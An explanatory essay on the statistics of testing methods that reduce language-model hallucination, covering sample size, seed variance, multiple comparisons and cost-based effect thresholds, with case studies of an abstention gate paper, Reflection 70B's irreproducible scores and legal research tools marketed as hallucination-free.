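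Here m is the number of claims per answer, and ρ measures how alike claims from the same answer are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than claims from different answers, and 1 if each answer's claims are either all true or all false. For 100 biographies with 30 claims each and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 440 independent ones. Making the biographies longer would add little, because at this ρ, 100 answers of any length carry no more information than 500 independent claims.

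The same assumption weakens the human check of the HalluHard judge. Its 120 or so claims came from ten replies, so at ρ = 0.2 they would be equivalent to fewer than 40 independent claims, too few to establish that the judge is better than SAFE. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and researchers should estimate ρ from their own data. It is simpler to calculate one score per answer and compare the two systems prompt by prompt.

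Questions can also come in related groups, such as several about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on the DROP benchmark, which has many questions per passage, and raised it by 10% on RACE-H, which has only about three. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on sets of 100 maths problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from set to set. When the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. A hallucination benchmark that generates its questions by putting new names into a few templates could have the same problem.

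Even when two models answer the same questions, a benchmark can be too small to confirm the difference between them. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models differed by 6.6 points, which should take only 432 questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. A method that prevents fabrication in history but not in law would produce the same kind of uneven gap.

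Whether to make this allowance depends on the claim. *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST of work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Those 14 subjects can be treated as fixed if the claim is only about them, but they are a small sample if the claim is that a method reduces hallucination in general.

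### One training run is a sample of one

A paired test on thousands of questions can show that two trained models differ, but not that the training method caused the difference. Training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines the order of the data and the answers sampled during training, so the same method produces a different model with another seed.

Suppose hallucination rates from runs of the same method with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one run of the new method and one run of the control then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points from the seeds alone. A 5-point gain from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence. Detecting a true 5-point effect with 80% power would take about seven runs of each method, even with unlimited test questions.

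The three-point figure is an assumption. Some methods will vary less between runs, and others far more, as Mao and colleagues' sham-reward runs did. Seven runs may cost too much for a large model, but three runs on a small one would at least show whether the seed matters. Sampling more answers from one trained model doesn't help, because they all come from the same training run. Prompted revision loops and untrained gates avoid the problem because they involve no training.

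### Many benchmarks, many settings

A team that tries four settings of a useless method on ten benchmarks makes 40 comparisons. At the 5% level, it should expect two significant results by chance, one of them favourable.

Dividing the 5% among the 40 comparisons solves this, as it does for gate thresholds, but Kotawala calculates that keeping the same power then requires 2.11 times as many questions, or about 710 instead of 340 in the running example. The correction is also stricter than necessary when comparisons share questions, because their errors tend to occur together. For tests with at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which takes this overlap into account.

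Repeatedly checking the results has a similar effect. If a team adds questions in batches and stops at the first significant result, it has more chances of getting a false positive. Kotawala used a threshold that stays valid however often the results are checked, which multiplied the number of questions needed on MMLU-Pro by 2.15.

Evaluators need fewer questions if they name one main benchmark and one main measure in advance and treat everything else as exploratory. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends this kind of preregistration. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on different questions from those used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final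 test, fewer than the 340 needed here. The guidance adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. A team measuring a small effect should probably reverse the split.

### How large an effect must be to matter

With enough questions, a fall of a tenth of a point becomes significant. Whether it is worth having depends on the cost of a wrong answer compared with a missing one. Let the loss of one correct answer cost 1 unit and a wrong answer cost k units. If a method produces W fewer wrong answers and C fewer correct ones per 100 questions, and costs m units to run, then

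net benefit = kW − C − m

The method is worth using when W is greater than the smallest useful effect, (C + m)/k. If running costs are negligible, the method has to avoid more than 1/k false answers for each correct answer it loses.

Suppose a method loses 4 correct answers per 100 questions. In a chatbot that helps people remember film titles, users spot most mistakes at once, so a wrong answer might do half as much harm as a missing one (k = 0.5). With no running cost, the smallest useful fall in wrong answers is 4/0.5 = 8 points. The 5-point fall would make this product worse, with a net benefit of 0.5 × 5 − 4 = −1.5 units per 100 questions.

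If a hospital uses the method in a tool that looks up drug doses, a pharmacist spends a minute finding the dose when the tool abstains, but a wrong dose could injure someone, so this example uses k = 20. If the extra checking also causes delays that add a loss of 16 units per 100 questions, the smallest useful fall is (4 + 16)/20 = 1 point, and a 5-point fall has a net benefit of 100 − 20 = 80 units.

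The developer should compare the confidence interval with this minimum as well as with zero. Suppose a paired test of 1,000 questions finds 80 fixes and 30 breaks. The fall is 5 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 7, which is highly significant. The hospital should adopt the method because the whole interval is above its minimum of 1 point, but the film chatbot's developer should reject it because the whole interval is below the chatbot's minimum of 8 points.

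The figure of 4 lost correct answers is also an estimate, though this calculation treats it as known. A more careful analysis would score every question with the earlier rule of +1, 0 or −k, then calculate an interval for the average paired difference and compare it with the running cost. With k = 20, a few wrong answers can dominate that average, so the interval may be wide.

The smallest useful effect also determines how many questions the test needs. The film chatbot's developer would need about 140 to detect an 8-point fall if feedback corrected 10% of the answers and made another 2% wrong. The hospital would need about 3,900 to detect a 1-point fall if feedback corrected 3% and made another 2% wrong.

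## How much to believe a first result

Many first tests of a new method use 100 questions or fewer, and readers mostly hear about the tests that went well. This selection makes early estimates too high on average, even if every team reports its result honestly.

### Why significant results from small tests run high

A pilot that gives each system about 100 separate questions has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so an observed effect must be at least about 10 points (1.96 × 5 = 9.8) to reach significance. Suppose a method lowers the true hallucination rate by 3 points, and 1,000 teams each run such a pilot. About 87 teams would find a significant improvement. Their estimates would average 12 points, four times the true effect, and even the smallest would be more than three times the true effect. About 5 teams would find that the method significantly increased hallucination. The average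 over all 1,000 pilots would still be about 3 points, so the exaggeration comes entirely from selecting only the significant results.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 when a test has 80% power, but it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. With a standard error of 5 points, 80% power requires a true effect of 14 points.

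A large sample doesn't help if the effect is small enough. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, but most known influences change the sex ratio at birth by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have a one-in-five chance of being in the wrong direction.

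An exaggerated first result can also make the follow-up study too small. A team that plans for a 12-point effect when the true effect is 3 points will use about a sixteenth of the questions it needs. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend basing the assumed effect on outside evidence instead of the pilot.

Lakens (2025) argues in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* that the exaggeration ratio doesn't help researchers design or interpret studies. Lakens would rather teach people to calculate the smallest observed effect that can reach significance, 9.8 points in this example. Gelman replies that the ratio is still worth using regularly. Both accept that selecting significant results inflates estimates, so their disagreement hardly affects how to read a pilot.

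### How likely a significant finding is to be real

Suppose researchers test 100 ideas for reducing hallucination, and 20 of them work. With 30% power, the tests detect 6 of those 20. If 5% of the 80 useless ideas also pass, that adds 4 false positives, so 6 of the 10 significant findings (60%) are real. With 80% power, the tests detect 16 of the working ideas, so 16 of the 20 significant findings (80%) are real. A pilot with a standard error of 5 points has about 30% power when the true effect is 7 points.

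The calculation assumes that an idea either works by a fixed amount or does nothing, and that one idea in five works, which is a guess. If only one in twenty worked, fewer than half of the significant findings would be real even at 80% power. The calculation also assumes that exactly 5% of useless ideas pass. If researchers use the usual two-sided test and count only improvements, 2.5% pass, and the share of significant findings that are real rises to 75% at 30% power and 89% at 80% power. If they try several settings and report the best, many more useless ideas can pass. If 20% passed, only 27% of the significant findings at 30% power would be real. "Real" here means only that the effect isn't zero, so a real effect may still be much smaller than reported.

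John Ioannidis made this kind of reasoning famous in 2005. In the reply that Lakens published, Gelman values Ioannidis's paper but warns against applying it directly to data because its assumptions are so strong. The percentages are best used to compare weak and strong tests, not to estimate the chance that any one paper's result is true.

### A small study from start to finish

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, the 2026 paper by Angelina Hintsanen that combined an instruction to abstain with a gate, is a good study to appraise because it reports its design and limits clearly. The gate computes three signals, each between 0 and 1:

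- Self-consistency, A, is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- Paraphrase stability, P, measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the answer to a rephrased question.
- Citation coverage, C, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. It is 0 if there is no text.

The risk score is

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and the gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. Hintsanen wrote 50 test items, ten of each of five types: answerable questions, questions whose answer the text lacks, questions with two conflicting sources, questions with related but unhelpful text, and unanswerable questions that demand a confident reply. Three OpenAI models answered them in four arms. The composite arm withholds an answer if either the model refuses or the gate objects. The table shows the share of items on which each version hallucinated.

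| Arm | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Composite | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The effect of the instruction is convincing for these items. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, hallucinations fell from 25 items to 3, far more than chance would explain. But 40 of the 50 items called for abstention, so a system that never answered would have no hallucinations and 80% accuracy. The gate alone was 76% to 82% accurate, so by this measure it was no better than never answering. The composite reached 96% to 98% because it also answered nine of the ten answerable questions correctly on each model.

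The evidence that the gate adds anything to the instruction is much weaker, because the only improvement is a single item on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full system makes about 22 model calls per question.

With the gate alone, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o hallucinated on 7 of 10 items with conflicting evidence. The 95% interval is roughly 40% to 89%, so the exact figure means little, but the failure itself is believable because it follows from the mechanism. The models picked one source and kept to it, so their answers were consistent and used words that appeared in the text. At the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), S is 0.54, just low enough to pass. Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in semantic entropy when errors repeat. Hintsanen suggests adding a check for contradictions between the sources.

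The paper also says the gate protects answers that the instruction would wrongly suppress. The evidence for this is one question per model. On both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the gate released answers to all ten answerable questions, while the instruction led the model to decline one.

A larger test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supplied text and counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. The gate and the composite both abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions. The instruction alone produced abstention on 100% with the two newer models but only 62% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This supports the claim that a gate can enforce abstention when a model follows instructions poorly, but it doesn't show that the gate can detect a false answer. Without supplied text, C is zero, so even three identical answers pass only if P is at least 0.35. If only two of the three agree, P must be at least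 0.68. The gate probably withheld many correct answers, which the test could not count.

In the same test on GPT-4o mini, the composite let 2 answers through and the instruction alone let none through. Adding a gate can only block more answers, so the model must have refused less often on the composite run. This suggests that a difference of 2 in 100 can arise by chance, which is another reason to ignore the drop from 3 items to 2 on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

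The most useful next test would compare the composite with the instruction alone on several hundred new questions, half of them answerable, including some that the model can answer correctly without any text. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4% would take nearly 400 questions, even if the gate never made an item worse. Hintsanen did not vary the wording of the instruction, and a better wording might remove the remaining errors without the gate. The paper sensibly commits to concluding that the gate adds no value if a larger replication finds no fewer hallucinations with the composite than with the instruction alone.

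### Fewer altered records, worse triage

A small sample can be enough when the effect is large. In the 2025 workshop paper *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair*, Wilkerson and Leake asked Llama 3 70B to judge how urgently emergency patients needed care. The model had to pick the most similar of ten earlier patients and reason from that patient's record, but it often changed details such as the heart rate when it copied the record.

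Their repair module compares the copied record with the originals. If it finds a near match, it sends the model the correct record and a list of the differences, along with a prompt for a new version. If nothing matches, it prompts the model to choose again. After three failed attempts, it flags the case for human review.

In initial tests with 25 patients, the module cut altered records by 70% to 100%, depending on the prompt and the sampling temperature. In the hardest setting at temperature 0, altered records fell from 17 of 25 to 3. Chance can't plausibly explain that drop, and rerunning the prompt alone cut the number by at most half. But that control was weak. It allowed one retry at temperature 0, where a model tends to give the same answer again, while the module allowed three attempts.

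Whenever the module finds a near match, it also has the correct record, so a program could paste that record in without using the model. The result therefore provides little evidence about open questions, where no one has a perfect reference to compare answers against.

Triage accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of prompt and temperature, for example from 40% to 28%, and rose in only one. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some of the altered records had been useful additions to the real ones. Each drop amounts to only a few patients, and all 15 combinations use the same 25 people, so the harm is less certain than the repair. Still, a hospital would have no reason to adopt the module on this evidence, because the triage decisions it cares about did not improve.

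### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B language model trained to draft an answer, look for mistakes and write a corrected answer. The aim was to let the model correct its own hallucinations, as The Decoder (2024) reported. According to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*, Shumer's team claimed unprecedented benchmark results, including over 99% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

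Outside testers could not match the scores. Five days after the announcement, Shumer apologised, writing "I got ahead of myself," according to IBM's summary of the affair. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024) reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, also admitted that the scores had not been reproducible. Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem and materials for others to test the model. The post-mortem's main finding was that a bug in the original code had raised several of the scores and that Chaudhary could not reproduce all of them, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*.

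The team had checked its training data for overlap with the test questions before the launch. That was a reasonable precaution against one kind of false result, but it could not catch an error in the code. An independent run with different code found the error within days.

The failure discredits the announced scores but not the idea of training a model to check itself. VeriFY later trained similar self-checking and replaced many wrong answers with abstentions, though it made much smaller claims.

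### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Some legal research tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results. In marketing these tools to paying customers, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found no evidence for such promises, so they tested three tools in spring 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

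Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI had the same rate as Lexis+ AI but gave far fewer usable answers. It refused to answer or left out its sources on 62% of questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining answers, nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI.

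The conflict with the vendors was partly about definitions. Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it named a real case by another judge. The citation linked to a real document, so it met the advertised promise in a narrow sense, but the answer was false.

TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* reports that many readers objected, fairly, to the first version of the Stanford study because it compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, a different kind of product. Within weeks, the researchers added Westlaw's main research tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that one likely reason is the length of Westlaw's answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+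 AI and so had more room for at least one error.

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had shown a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). That may be true, since Magesh and colleagues chose some questions to probe known weaknesses, and everyday questions could be easier. But the company did not publish its tests. With 202 questions, the 17% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, which still rules out the promised rate of zero.

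### What later tests of legal tools add

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 research questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The products scored 74% to 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised legal tools but cited weaker sources.

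This is encouraging, but it isn't a retest of the products that Magesh and colleagues examined. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. Letting vendors see their scores before deciding whether to publish them has much the same effect as publishing only significant results.

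*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems that combine document search with a language model. Between 8% and 48% of their answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The best system used GPT-5, with rates of 20% on European data protection law and 8% on a national civil code. These figures need some caution because the study also gives 16 rates that count only contradicted claims, and 5 of them are higher than the matching rates that include unsupported claims too, which should be impossible.

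The two academic studies also disagree about questions built on a false premise. The tools Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on these, but Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on them in a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts. Magesh and colleagues had only 22 such questions, so neither pattern is a safe basis for choosing a tool.

Court cases show that the problem continues, but not how common it is. LLRX reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with the current version of CoCounsel. The cases cited in the brief were all real.

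### Sharing early results

People often cite Reflection 70B as a warning against early announcements, but it also shows why openness helps. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, praised the people who immediately tried to reproduce the scores and asked for the model's weights. "That is science acting correctly," she said. The legal study also improved after critics read its first version.

Waiting for journal publication also has drawbacks. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and the journal version appeared in April 2025. LexisNexis had already released a second generation of its tool when the preprint came out in 2024. If the researchers had shared nothing until the journal accepted the paper, lawyers would have had only the vendors' claims for another year.

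Results that stay private help even less. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) found that New York's rules and guidance on legal AI repeatedly tell lawyers and legal aid groups to run their own pilots. Each organisation then tests a tool on whatever documents it has and keeps the result to itself, so the next one has to start again.

The argument for stricter standards is that people act on claims before anyone checks them, and the person who made the claim may not be the one who suffers the consequences. A lawyer who trusts a "hallucination-free" tool can face sanctions for its false output. Williams also points out that the duty to test these tools often falls on the people least able to do so, including those who represent themselves in court.

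Researchers should share small studies early, with all the test items and outputs, as long as they don't present a pilot as proof that a method works. But a company should have to publish much stronger evidence before it sells a tool for court filings. Hintsanen's paper largely meets the standard for a pilot, since it lists its weaknesses and the results that would count against it. However, its claim that low hallucination "required" both parts goes beyond the data.

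### From pilot to field use

Each stage of testing justifies a different decision.

| Stage | What it needs | What success justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few dozen items, with every output available | A larger test |
| Controlled study | Suitable controls, enough questions and a main measure chosen in advance | The claim that the method works on these models and questions, and a trial in which people check every answer |
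| Independent replication | Another team, new questions and a different judge | The claim that the effect survives outside the original setup, and a limited release |
| Field use | Real users, with records of errors, abstentions and what users catch | Routine use for that task, with new tests after each major update |

The composite gate and the case-repair module are at the pilot stage. TruthRL has reached the second stage because Wei and colleagues compared it with a plain right-or-wrong reward on the same questions.

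Replication changes the odds that a finding is real more than any refinement of the original analysis. In the earlier example, 6 of 10 significant findings were real. If another team repeats all ten tests with 80% power, about 5 findings replicate, and 96% of those are real. Of the findings that don't replicate, 24% are real. The new estimates are also less exaggerated, provided that the second team publishes whatever it finds. These benefits depend on the second test having different flaws from the first, because two tests that use the same biased judge can produce the same wrong result.

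A replication can also narrow a claim rather than confirm or refute it. When Luo and colleagues re-ran Binary RAR, it helped Llama 3.1 8B but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, the model used for the original headline result. This is some encouragement for developers using Llama, but those using Qwen should test the method before relying on it.

No benchmark measures how serious the errors are in field use or whether users notice them. Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations in legal work, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many filings used AI. Requiring human review doesn't ensure that errors are caught. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output, but a lawyer filed invented material anyway. Reviewers can look up a suspicious citation, but to find a relevant case that the tool left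 out, they have to do the research again. A field trial should therefore have experts redo a random sample of the work from scratch and count what both the tool and its users missed.
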